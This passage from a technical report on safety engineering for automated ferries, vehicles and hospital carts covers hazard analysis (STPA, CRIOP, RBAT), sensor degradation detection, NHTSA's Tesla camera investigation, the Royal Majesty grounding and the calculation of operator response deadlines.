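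ISO 34502 sorts critical road scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perception (such as a blinded camera), in other traffic (a car cutting in) or in control of the vehicle (a patch of ice). Designers can use these groups to find what is missing from a list that consists almost entirely of traffic conflicts. They can also combine the groups, for instance by having a car cut in while the camera is blinded.

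### A ferry, a kayak and a lost lidar

In this example, a small ferry like the one in Trondheim has lidar, radar, cameras and an operator ashore. It loses its lidar in fog while a kayak is crossing. The design and figures are hypothetical.

The loss to prevent is death or injury, on the ferry or in the kayak. Two hazards could lead to it: the ferry comes too close to another craft, or it moves so abruptly that passengers fall. The control loop has two directions:

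- **Commands:** operator → automation → thrusters → movement of the ferry
- **Feedback:** ferry and surroundings → sensors → automation → operator's screen

The operator therefore sees the kayak only if the ferry's sensors detect it. The table applies the four STPA questions in order, first to the automation and then to the operator.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
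| Automation | Does not slow down after losing lidar in fog | Treat water without lidar coverage as unknown, never as clear. Go slowly enough to stop within the range at which the other sensors reliably detect a kayak. |
| Automation | Brakes so hard that passengers fall, or stops in another vessel's path | Limit the braking force, and check nearby traffic before choosing where to stop. |
| Automation | Alerts the operator only when a camera detects the kayak | Send the alert as soon as the lidar drops out. |
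| Automation | Speeds up again when lidar data returns for a moment | Wait for a set period of steady data. |
| Operator | Does not order a stop, because the screen shows no kayak | Show which kinds of craft the remaining sensors could miss. |
| Operator | Tells the ferry to resume with a kayak nearby | Block the command until a sensor that can detect kayaks has covered the path. |
| Operator | Orders a stop too late | Make the ferry slow down without waiting for the operator. |
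| Operator | Ends a stop when the first kayak has passed, although a second is following | Check the whole path again before every restart. |

The ferry must be able to slow down unaided because an operator may not have time to intervene. Suppose the cameras can pick out a kayak at 40 metres in this fog, and the radar does not show it. If the two craft approach each other at 2 metres per second, they will meet in 20 seconds. The ferry takes 8 seconds to stop, which leaves 12 seconds for someone to decide. An operator who needs 30 seconds to understand the situation cannot prevent the collision.

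The last step of STPA is to look for causes, each of which needs its own remedy. In the first row, the ferry does not slow down. The software may interpret missing lidar echoes as open water, or fog may produce false but plausible echoes, so that the software does not detect the loss. The command to slow down may also reach the thrusters late. Finally, a current may carry the ferry on even though the thrusters respond correctly and every other component is working.

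The requirements can also create new scenarios. If the fog persists, blocking the resume command could strand 12 people in the middle of the channel. The designer then needs a safe way to bring them in, perhaps behind a guide boat, and has to analyse that scenario as well.

Requirements also have to be specific enough to test. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) identified 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated car and turned them into safety constraints. One constraint was that the system must always provide a valid trajectory on a highway, but a tester would still need to know what makes a trajectory valid. Similarly, the requirement that the ferry travel "slowly enough" has to specify a maximum speed for each detection range.

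### Walking an operator through the scenario

The STPA table includes the case where an operator sees an empty screen and tells the ferry to resume, but it cannot show how likely real operators are to do that. A CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability) study can explore this before the control room exists. In its scenario analysis, operators and designers go through an incident event by event, asking what the operator would notice, how they would interpret it, what they would decide and whether they could carry out that decision.

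*Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* applied an adapted version of the method to a prototype screen for a ferry's control centre. Its scenarios came from the concept of operations and a preliminary hazard analysis, so the walk-through could easily miss any hazard that those left out. In *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, Hoem (2022) built a broader framework around the method. Hoem objects that risk assessment is too often done separately from design, to check whether a finished product meets a target. A walk-through with operators can improve the design while it is still easy to change, though Hoem acknowledges that the framework needs further testing.

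A walk-through cannot show how quickly an operator would react after three uneventful hours, because the participants know that something is about to go wrong.

Designers can also check whether the list covers enough kinds of intervention. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) sorts interventions by whether the vehicle is moving or has stopped, who asked for help and why, which gives 20 combinations. The ministry treats the remote operator as a possible source of hazards as well as a safeguard. It also cites European rules under which scenarios should include the operator's absence, so the ferry's list needs an entry in which nobody answers the alert.

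### Ranking by severity, exposure and time

RBAT ranks scenarios by the severity of the worst outcome, exposure to the hazard and the strength of the safeguards. Exposure is low if the hazard is present for less than 1 per cent of the operating time in a given phase of the voyage, medium up to 10 per cent and high above that. Kvinnesland and colleagues do not estimate how often the initial failure will occur, because the likelihood of a design error is hard to determine. Hoem likewise considers accurate numerical risk estimates unfeasible for autonomous ships, because there is little operating data and much depends on complex software.

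The harbour example shows why frequency alone is a poor guide to which scenarios are critical. Exposure to other ships is high, but the vessel stays below 5 knots, so a collision with one would probably cause injuries and no deaths. Exposure to rowing boats is only medium, but a collision with one could still kill several people at that speed. Kayaks may not appear on radar at all, so no radar alarm would sound. The remaining risk from kayaks can therefore be greater than the risk from ships, even though the vessel meets fewer kayaks.

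In RBAT, analysts consider time when they judge whether an operator's intervention counts as a safeguard, but they don't score it separately. For a system that depends on people, a column for the margin between the response deadline and the maximum response time, T_DL − T_MR, is worth adding. If the 12 seconds in the ferry example are the deadline and the operator needs 30, the margin is minus 18 seconds. That scenario calls for a redesign even if fog and kayaks rarely coincide. If the lidar fails before departure, however, the ferry can stay at the quay.

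Ranking scenarios by severity can also give a different order from ranking them by the time available to respond. *Hazards and Risks of Automated Passenger Ferry Operations in Norway* examined one planned service for up to 25 people on a 2.5-kilometre route close to shore, and another for up to 130 people on a 16-kilometre fjord crossing. More people are at risk on the fjord crossing, but open water may give an operator longer to respond.

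Experts will not always agree on the scores. In *A novel risk assessment process*, Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues ranked scenarios for an autonomous inland ship by uncertainty as well as frequency and severity. This is useful because a scenario with a moderate score and much disagreement may need more study than one that everyone rates slightly higher.

### Combinations and common causes

Section 7.9 of IMO's MASS Code covers both single failures and common-cause events. It calls for mainly independent layers of protection, with more layers where the risk is greater.

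Combinations of events can be much more common than their separate rates suggest, so designers may wrongly leave them out. Suppose a ferry's lidar fails on one in 1,000 clear crossings, and one crossing in 50 is foggy. If fog had no effect on the lidar, fog and lidar failure would coincide once in 50,000 crossings. But if fog disables the lidar on half of all foggy crossings, they coincide once in 100, or 500 times as often.

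Nobody can analyse every combination, since 20 possible failures make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It makes sense to start with failures that have something in common. Kvinnesland and colleagues look for shared components, shared surroundings, reliance on the same service and similar designs. Two programs may run on one computer, a fire may damage two systems in the same room, or two thrusters may depend on one power supply. Two satellite receivers from different manufacturers may respond the same way to an unexpected signal because both had to meet similar requirements.

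If a ferry's collision-avoidance software and its operator both rely on the same camera, fog can make both safeguards fail. Kvinnesland and colleagues therefore count no more safeguards than there are independent ways to detect the problem. They also require a second safeguard to work even if the first had no effect.

A single cause can affect more than one vehicle at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis stuck at dark traffic lights. RBAT does not directly handle incidents involving several vessels, so analysts have to add them separately.

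### Checking the list against experience

Before the Norwegian shuttle-bus trials, the operators had to carry out a risk assessment. They worried most that an abrupt stop would throw passengers to the floor, so they introduced lower speeds, seat belts, passenger limits and road signs. Hoem and colleagues report that the buses covered almost 22,000 kilometres at five sites, with about 40,500 passengers and no injuries. The buses stopped abruptly when cyclists passed close by, and snow, vegetation and lamp posts disturbed the sensors. The operators had predicted the danger correctly, but experience showed how many ordinary things could cause it. If the list of critical scenarios had covered only collisions, these abrupt stops would have been classed as successes.

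The transport carts at St. Olav hospital in Trondheim add maintenance and clutter to the list. Most of the reported incidents were minor crashes after someone left an object on the route, and the sensors could not detect every obstacle. Software updates also caused problems, which Hoem and colleagues attribute to poor testing and the number of suppliers involved. Each of the 21 carts had about 15 emergency stops a year that required new components, or roughly 315 in total. Staff reported only 100 to 130 incidents a year, so the incident count probably understates how often they had to step in.

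Loss of positioning sent the small-scale AutoFerry prototype in Trondheim into the harbour. The published summary of the ferry's analysis does not list loss of positioning among the main hazards, although it could come under software failure. It deserves its own entry because "stop and hold position" is a common fallback, and a ferry that does not know its position may be unable to do it. Hoem and colleagues also found that nobody was systematically collecting data on failures or unforeseen events in these early ship trials, and that the Norwegian Maritime Authority did not require it.

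Local staff can supply scenarios before a vehicle has run. Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, interviewed 13 people who worked in traffic safety, bus driving, event management and marshalling at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, where a level 4 shuttle was due to run. In two sessions of about an hour, the participants marked incidents on a map of the route. The researchers turned these into 105 scenarios and classified each by whether it would challenge the vehicle's perception, manoeuvring or decision-making.

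| Challenge to the vehicle | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Perception only | 7 |
| Manoeuvring only | 4 |
| Decision-making only | 7 |
| Perception and manoeuvring | 42 |
| Perception and decision-making | 15 |
| Manoeuvring and decision-making | 2 |
| All three | 28 |

Some 83 per cent of the scenarios combined at least two challenges, and 88 per cent involved perception. (The paper's text gives 14 scenarios with a single challenge, but its table gives 18, and only 18 fits the total of 105.) The incidents included a stag jumping a fence, rolls of carpet in the road and a forklift truck on the wrong side. The researchers had not expected one group, in which the venue's control centre changed the traffic rules. Staff might reverse the flow of traffic or send cars through a car park, and a royal visit could suspend all transport. An automated vehicle would have no direct way to learn of these changes.

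The interviews produced a varied list at very little cost, but the percentages describe what 13 people at one unusual site remembered, not accident rates. Medojevic and colleagues acknowledge that single sessions may have missed seasonal events, and that they did not formally check whether further interviews would have added scenarios. The questions covered obstacles, traffic, weather and other local events, so the catalogue is no substitute for an analysis of sensor failure. The researchers also did not test whether a remote operator could resolve the incidents, and they expect that neither the vehicle nor the operator could resolve some of them.

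### Events that nobody foresaw

The event that causes an accident may be one that nobody listed. Few designers would have thought of carpet rolls, for example. Hoem and colleagues include incidents that the automation's designers did not foresee among the main safety challenges of autonomous transport.

The best approach is to plan for lost capabilities as well as named causes. A ferry that can't detect small craft needs to slow down, whether the cause is fog, a dirty lens, a loose cable or something that has never happened before. Nobody can list every possible cause, but a ferry has a limited number of capabilities to lose: detecting objects, knowing its position, steering, stopping, generating power, communicating and reaching an operator. RBAT applies this approach to safeguards, which can rate above the lowest grades only if they work "regardless of what caused the unsafe condition".

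Planning for lost capabilities works only if something detects the loss, and a silent failure may give no sign of it. A vehicle can also have every capability intact and still misunderstand the situation, as it might when a marshal in Birmingham waves it the wrong way down a one-way road. Such planning would not help there unless the designer also included the ability to recognise an unfamiliar situation, which is much harder to specify or test.

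Designers still need to name the causes of failure, because a list of capabilities does not show which ones will fail together. An engineer who plans separately for camera failure and lidar failure may rely on each sensor to cover for the other, even though fog can disable both at once.

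## Detecting that a sensor has failed or is degraded

Some lost capabilities are easy to detect. For example, a lidar without power stops sending data, which software can detect within a second. Failures are harder to detect when data keep arriving. Whether such a failure is detected depends partly on the sensor and partly on how the rest of the system uses its output, so the same fault can raise an alarm on one ship and go unnoticed on another.

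### How sensors fail

| Failure | Sensors most affected | Silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost signal, such as a cut cable | All | Usually not, unless another system fills the gap with estimates |
| Frozen output | Cameras, position receivers, speed sensors | Yes, unless software checks that the data are fresh |
| Bias or slow drift | Misaligned radar and lidar, compasses, speed sensors | Yes |
| Dirt, ice or water on the sensor | Cameras and lidar; radar under ice or wet snow | Often, if the blockage is partial |
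| Fog, rain, snow and dust | Cameras and lidar; radar in very heavy rain | Often, because range shrinks gradually |
| Glare | Cameras | Often |
| Jamming | Satellite positioning | Usually not |
| False satellite signals | Satellite positioning and everything that uses its position or time | Yes |
| Common cause | Several sensors at once | Often, because the sensors still agree with each other |

A frozen camera image of an empty road looks the same as a live one. Readings from a biased sensor can look just as plausible. If a knock turns a ship's radar two degrees out of line, a vessel one nautical mile away appears about 65 metres to the side of its true position, and a vessel six nautical miles away appears almost 400 metres off.

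Weather is awkward because it rarely disables a sensor outright. Kivikangas, Koskinen and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report*, sorted fog into five classes by visibility. The two densest classes start at 244 metres and 61 metres. A rough calculation shows how much separates them for a lidar. Meteorologists define visibility, more or less, as the distance over which fog cuts a beam of light to 5 per cent of its strength. A lidar pulse has to travel out and back, so the share that survives a round trip to an object at distance d, in visibility V, is about:

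0.05^(2d/V)

For a kayak 40 metres away, that gives 37 per cent at a visibility of 244 metres and 2 per cent at 61 metres. The formula assumes that fog dims laser light as much as visible light, and it leaves out false echoes from the droplets. The lidar has no fault to report at either visibility. It receives fewer echoes, and a missing echo looks the same as open water.

With rain, a different problem is how to measure it. Kivikangas and colleagues tested a forklift, a truck, an airport baggage tractor and a port vehicle for AWARD, a European project on automated transport in bad weather. The definition they cited puts heavy rain at more than 7.6 millimetres per hour, averaged over an hour. On the proving ground they used peaks of up to 100 millimetres per hour, because real storms can exceed that for a few minutes. Three minutes at that rate deposit only 5 millimetres, so an hour with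 one such burst and no other rain would count as moderate. An operational envelope that limits hourly rainfall could therefore allow a burst that blinds the sensors.

The testers ran each scenario about 20 times against success criteria they had set beforehand. That is enough to expose obvious faults, but at 95 per cent confidence, 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. After the trials, Kivikangas and colleagues recommended changes to sensors, braking and safety margins, and all the vehicles went on to further testing with a safety driver.

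Designers need to know each sensor's detection range in each kind of weather. NHTSA asked Tesla how far away its system can detect an object, and how far away it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The difference between the two distances matters because a planner may respond differently to an unidentified shape than to a pedestrian.

### Jamming and false satellite signals

Signals from positioning satellites are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammer drowns them in noise, and the receiver normally reports that it has no position. A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position, and the receiver's quality indicators may still look normal.

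In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea near Jddah, and maritime analysts blamed interference with its satellite positioning. On 1 September 2025, the European Commission said jamming had disrupted navigation the previous day on an aircraft carrying its president, Ursula von der Leyen, to Plovdiv in Bulgaria, but the tracking service Flightradar24 said the aircraft's transponder had reported good satellite reception throughout the flight. An operator needs a recording of the raw signals to settle such a disagreement, so storing them on board is worthwhile.

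Interference at sea can also corrupt a ship's information about nearby traffic, because ships broadcast their own satellite positions over the automatic identification system. If a spoofer covers a whole strait, a ship may have false positions for itself and its neighbours at the same time. A second satellite receiver would probably accept the same false signals. Radar distances to a charted headland, depth soundings and a speed sensor do not depend on satellites, so they can expose the error.

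### From self-tests to confidence monitoring

Designers combine several checks because each one misses failures that another can find.

The simplest way to detect a failed sensor is a self-test, in which the sensor measures its own voltage, temperature and internal signals and sends a status flag with its data. Time stamps and counters can reveal frozen output. So can unchanging data, because electronic noise makes successive pictures from a working camera almost always differ. These checks find broken hardware easily, but they don't detect the effects of fog on a lidar, because its hardware still works as designed. A status flag is also useless if the receiving program ignores it.

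The second check compares each measurement with a prediction. If a ship was at a known point a second ago and is moving at 7 metres per second, software can predict where it should be now. Call the measurement z, the prediction ẑ and the normal spread of the difference σ. The software raises a flag when

|z − ẑ| > kσ

where k sets how tolerant the check is. A sudden jump of 100 metres is easy to catch. The choice of k is harder than it looks. With k = 3 and normally distributed errors, only 0.27 per cent of healthy measurements exceed the limit, but a check that runs ten times a second would still produce about 97 false flags an hour. Designers therefore usually wait for several flags in a row, or add up small differences over time.

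This check can miss slow drift. If the software starts each prediction from the previous measurement, a false position that moves by a few centimetres per step shifts the prediction too. Adding up the differences helps only if the prediction is based on something other than the suspect sensor.

Comparing different types of sensor provides an independent check. For example, radar may detect a stopped car where the camera shows an empty road. The conflict shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is right. The software can slow the vehicle until the two sensors agree, or take a majority vote if there is a third.

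### Why voting fails when sensors share a weakness

In two-out-of-three voting, the system accepts a value that at least two of its three sensors support. Suppose each sensor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Counting any two simultaneous errors as a failed vote, the probability of failure is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298, when p = 0.01

A vote among three sensors fails about 1 time in 3,400 if their errors are independent, compared with 1 in 100 for a single sensor. The improvement depends almost entirely on that independence. If one error in ten comes from a cause that affects all three sensors at once, the vote fails about 1 time in 800, and the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of those failures. If the sensors are three forward-facing cameras and glare causes every error, the vote fails 1 time in 100, so the second and third cameras do not reduce the failure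 rate.

Voting can also discard the right answer. If a vehicle with two cameras and one radar faces a low sun, both cameras may miss a stopped car that the radar detects, and they will outvote the radar. A better rule gives the cameras less weight in these conditions. It also treats "no object detected" as weaker evidence than a detection, because a blinded sensor produces the same result as a working sensor facing a clear road.

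The last check uses the perception software's own output. The software usually gives each object it detects a confidence score, and a general fall in scores can indicate that visibility is getting worse. But an object it never detects has no score, and neural networks can give high scores to wrong detections. Testing sensors on known targets is more reliable. The hypothetical ferry with the lost lidar could check its sensors against a fixed post on the quay each time it approached. If the lidar normally detects the post at 150 metres but today detects it only at 50, it has lost two-thirds of its range, whatever the cause. If the fog is patchy, though, the result may be out of date by mid-channel.

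### The price of false alarms

Suppose degradation occurs in 1 of every 1,000 hours. A detector catches 99 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal hours. In 100,000 hours there are 100 degraded hours, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 normal hours. The share of alerts that are real is:

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

About ten in every eleven of the detector's alerts are false, even though its stated performance looks excellent. Catching more of the real failures would barely change that, because the false alarms come from the very large number of hours in which the sensor is working normally.

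| Change to the example | Alerts that are real | Degraded hours missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1% |
| Detector catches every case | 9% | 0% |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% of normal hours | 50% | 1% |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 91% | 2% |
| Same detector, in conditions where 1 hour in 10 is degraded | 92% | 1% |

The calculated benefit of requiring two detectors to agree depends on their false alarms being unrelated, but a wet road with bright reflections could easily fool both. Waiting for agreement also delays detection, and a car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres every second.

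The last row is probably the most useful. An alert is much more likely to be correct in conditions that often degrade the sensor, even though the detector itself is no better. A car can calculate when the sun will be low and directly ahead, and a ship can receive a fog forecast. Designers can make the detector more sensitive at those times and less sensitive on a clear afternoon. The false-alarm rate may not stay at 1 per cent in the difficult conditions, so they would need to check it.

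How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what follows the alert. Let p be the probability that the sensor is degraded, F the cost of acting needlessly and M the cost of failing to act when it matters. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a degradation is 1,000 times as bad as briefly slowing down without need, the car should slow down whenever the probability of degradation, p, exceeds about 0.1 per cent. A 9 per cent chance is then more than enough to justify slowing down, but it may be far too low to justify a takeover request, because people start to disregard alarms that are usually false. One detector can therefore use a low threshold for slowing down automatically and a higher one for alerting a person.

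### Tesla's cameras in reduced visibility

The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving concerns software that detects degraded camera performance. Tesla developed this software when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, and distributed it as an update. Four crashes prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, which it upgraded to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal crash at Rimrock and another involving an injury. Electrek (2026) describes this stage as the last before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

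The alleged defect is that Full Self-Driving alerted the driver only immediately before impact, if at all. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Those two errors call for different checks. A car that the software was tracking 50 metres ahead cannot vanish, so losing it is evidence of degradation, and comparing detections with predicted positions could reveal the loss. If the software never detected the car, there is no predicted position to compare, so only another sensor or a measure of visibility would help.

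Tesla reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been on the cars. Tesla did not say that the update would have prevented those three, and it did not identify a possible effect on the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

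The investigation provides good evidence of how the detector can fail but very little of how often it does. NHTSA thinks the count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles may be too low, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently. The agency is examining six more incidents. It has also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help to turn the crash count into a rate, though mileage in glare or fog would be even more informative.

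#### The July 2026 request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. The seventh asks for the time between successive events when something obscures the cameras' view:

1. from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it;
2. from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
3. from initial detection until any alert to the driver;
4. from the alert until the system disengages.

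Tesla must also describe any braking or steering at or before disengagement, and name the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all.

A hypothetical example shows why each interval matters. A car is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 108 km/h, when glare hides a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The system takes two seconds to recognise the glare and one more to alert the driver, and it is due to disengage three seconds after that. The car would cover 180 metres in those six seconds, so it would hit the vehicle before the system disengaged. A manufacturer could truthfully say that drivers get three seconds' notice of disengagement, but this driver would have only two seconds between the alert and the collision.

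The response deadline, T_DL, applies only if the automation can keep the situation safe while it waits for help. A car with blinded cameras may have lost that ability before it gives any alert. Designers should therefore measure the available time from when the view is first obscured, because measuring from the alert will overestimate it. If the warning arrives only at impact, the driver cannot prevent the crash, however quickly they respond.

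NHTSA counts a crash if Full Self-Driving was engaged at any time in the preceding 15 seconds, so disengaging just before impact does not remove the crash from the total. The agency excludes visibility problems that the car can clear, such as ordinary rain that the wipers remove.

Several requests concern false alarms. Tesla has to supply counts of correct and incorrect detections for two versions of its software, with the thresholds it used. It also has to describe changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased missed detections. A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants the reasons and any safety studies. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed* reports that drivers had complained that repeated warnings were distracting in bad weather, and that Tesla introduced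 a display showing which cameras were obstructed. The more specific information is an improvement, but a yellow alert with no chime is easier to miss.

False braking is also a problem. On the same day that NHTSA sent its request, it closed a separate investigation into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That decision makes it harder to justify a large increase in missed degradation for the sake of smoother driving, though it does not mean that sudden braking is harmless in general.

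#### Tesla's case for cameras

According to dpa's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026), Tesla told the agency that the system is designed to detect visibility problems and alert drivers. In Tesla's manuals, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* calls visibility critical to the system, and *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* states that the car displays a message if something obstructs or blinds a camera. These warnings alert drivers to the general risk, but they do not help a driver who sees no message and reasonably concludes that the cameras are working.

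Tesla has made bolder claims in public than in its manuals. NHTSA asked it to justify examples of these claims, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

Musk's technical argument against radar and lidar is that sensors can contradict one another, and that confusion over which one to trust makes the car less safe. The argument has some merit, since a radar that mistakes a metal bridge for a stopped lorry can cause dangerous braking, and each extra sensor brings its own false alarms. But removing the radar to avoid contradictions doesn't correct the camera's errors. In the crashes where the cameras missed a vehicle ahead, a conflicting radar echo might have been the only warning. Test data would be needed to show whether that warning would have come in time, and how many needless stops the same radar would have caused elsewhere.

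Some of those data may exist. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked for the related messages, tests and safety assessments. The document's title is suggestive, but it proves little without the contents.

Tesla's other answer is to make better use of the cameras. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. This method uses the camera sensor's raw light readings without first processing them into an ordinary picture. It could recover detail that processing discards, but not light that fog or dust scatters before it reaches the lens, and the investigation covers those conditions too. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature and whether it would have improved detection in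 each crash.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the radar document, photon-counting, the individual crashes and the reduction of false braking. The answer on time intervals was still due on 12 August. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the case.

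### Thirty-three hours off course

The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had more than a day to discover that their satellite position was false, but they did not. The ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 10.25 p.m. the next day, it ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) sets out what the officers saw and did.

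About 52 minutes into the voyage, the GPS antenna cable had separated enough to cut off the signal. The cable ran across an area where people walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice, but investigators could not establish what pulled it loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind, waves and current that were pushing the ship west-south-west.

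The receiver detected its own failure. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise industry, it sounded an alarm for one second, displayed the letters DR and SOL in very small characters, and marked its data as invalid. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, so the officers probably could not hear the alarm, and the installer had not connected a louder external one. The autopilot's programmers had not made it check the invalid-data marker, so it kept steering by the estimated positions as if they came from satellites. The officers could see no change on the console display.

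The ship had an off-track alarm, which the NTSB found set to 200 metres. It offered no protection because the autopilot was using the false positions to check whether the ship was on track. At about 10 p.m., the master checked the displays, which showed the ship in the right place.

An error of 17 miles over 33 and a half hours is about half a mile an hour, which nobody would feel on a ship moving at 14 knots. A second position system on board, Loran-C, used radio stations on land and could have exposed the error. Shortly after departure, the navigator had compared the two systems and found them within about a mile of each other. The autopilot had no means of making that comparison. If the drift was roughly steady, an automatic check with a generous limit of two miles would have raised an alarm after about four hours, leaving more than 29 hours to find the loose cable.

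The officers could have compared the GPS position with another source by hand. They plotted the ship's position every hour, but took every position from the GPS, so their plots repeated its error. The chief officer testified that he also checked Loran-C at 5 and 6 p.m. and found a difference of about one mile. This is hard to reconcile with the ship's drift, which should have been around 14 miles by then.

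Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* relates that at about 6.45 p.m. the officer on watch saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a shoal about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he accepted it as the right buoy because it matched the GPS position. The next officer on watch never saw the second buoy but told the master that he had. When lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead, he took no action. The radar was set to a range of six miles, and Nantucket appeared on it only when the crew increased the range after the grounding.

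The NTSB named the officers' over-reliance on automation as part of the probable cause, together with poor training and deficiencies in the bridge system. It recommended several independent position receivers, automatic comparison between them, and a clear warning when data are invalid. It also called for a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how the failure of each component would affect the rest of the system. They would repeat the analysis whenever connected equipment changed, as it had on the *Royal Majesty*, where someone had moved the antenna several months before the grounding.

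The simplest remedy was an alarm that keeps sounding until someone switches it off. The NTSB concluded that such an alarm would have alerted the officers to the antenna problem shortly after they left Bermuda.

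## Working out how much time a person needs

An alarm that sounds until someone answers it helps only if there is still time to act. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had 33 hours, but a driver on a motorway may have less than two seconds, which is too little time to act even with an alarm.

Rødseth and colleagues' rule is that the response deadline (T_DL) must exceed the maximum response time (T_MR). A designer needs a figure for each to apply the rule, and the software also needs a value for T_DL while the vehicle is moving.

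### Calculating the deadline

Some automated systems can run unaided for a while but cannot calculate how long. Rødseth and colleagues call this partial automation, and under it the operator has to judge whether it is safe to leave the controls. Constrained automation can calculate this time, so the operator can leave for a known period.

Rødseth set out an early version of this idea in a paper in Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018). While the automation is in control, the designer considers every state the ship could enter next in which only a person can act. Each of those states must stay safe for longer than the operator needs to respond. They include states caused by failures. If losing a radar would require a person to take over, for example, the whole crew can go to bed only where the ship would stay safe long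 enough to wake them and get them to the bridge. Rødseth thought this approach should reduce inattention and lost awareness, but acknowledged that neither he nor his team had studied the effect.

Rødseth and colleagues put T_MR at roughly 1 minute for an operator who is awake but doing something else, and roughly 20 minutes for a sleeping crew. These figures indicate only the scale and are not measurements. The real values depend on a ship's procedures.

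The function with the shortest deadline sets T_DL for the whole ship and also determines who has to respond. If the power supply is about to fail, the ship needs an engineer, and a navigator on the bridge will not help much.

Both times consist of steps. On the machine's side, the designer starts with the time until harm occurs if nothing changes, then subtracts the time taken to detect the problem and send the alert, and the time the vehicle needs to brake, turn or stop:

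T_DL = T_harm − T_detect − T_act

For a remote operator, T_detect also includes network delay. T_MR covers the time the person needs to notice the alert, reach the controls, look around, understand the situation and decide what to do.

The fallback also takes time, so the wait for the operator must end early enough to leave time for it. In the ship controller that Rødseth and colleagues describe, the software keeps control while it waits for the operator, and starts the fallback when T_DL runs out. If the ship needs four minutes to stop, T_DL must run out at least four minutes before the ship would reach the hazard.

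### A car and a ship

A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when its sensors detect a stationary vehicle 120 metres ahead. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is:

v² / 2a = 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres

That leaves 45 metres, which the car covers in 1.5 seconds. Detection, the alert and the driver's reaction all have to fit into that time. If the driver starts braking after 2.7 seconds, the car has 39 metres left and hits the vehicle at about 75 km/h.

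The designer can make the sensors see further or the car go slower. The table shows how much of either it would take, with the same brakes:

| Time for detection, alert and reaction | Distance needed at 108 km/h | Maximum speed with a 120-metre view |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 120 metres | 108 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 165 metres | 86 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 225 metres | 66 km/h |
| 10 seconds | 375 metres | 40 km/h |
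| 20 seconds | 675 metres | 21 km/h |

Few people would buy a car that drove itself along a motorway at only 40 km/h, so in this scenario the car has to brake without waiting for the driver. If the sensors don't detect the other vehicle at all, as in some of the Tesla crashes, there may be no alert, and the driver can't start to respond until they notice the danger themselves.

A ship at 12 knots takes 10 minutes to reach a hazard two nautical miles away. If it needs the last three minutes to turn clear, seven minutes remain for a person to respond. That is plenty for an operator who is awake and needs one minute. A sleeping crew that needs 20 minutes would need an alert 23 minutes ahead, when the hazard is 4.6 nautical miles away.

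The operator has much less time if the hazard is also moving toward the ship. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each close a two-mile gap in five minutes. The turn still takes three minutes, which leaves the operator two. The sleeping crew would need an alert at 9.2 miles, so a rule that lets the crew sleep has to specify traffic and detection range as well as speed.

### How quickly drivers respond

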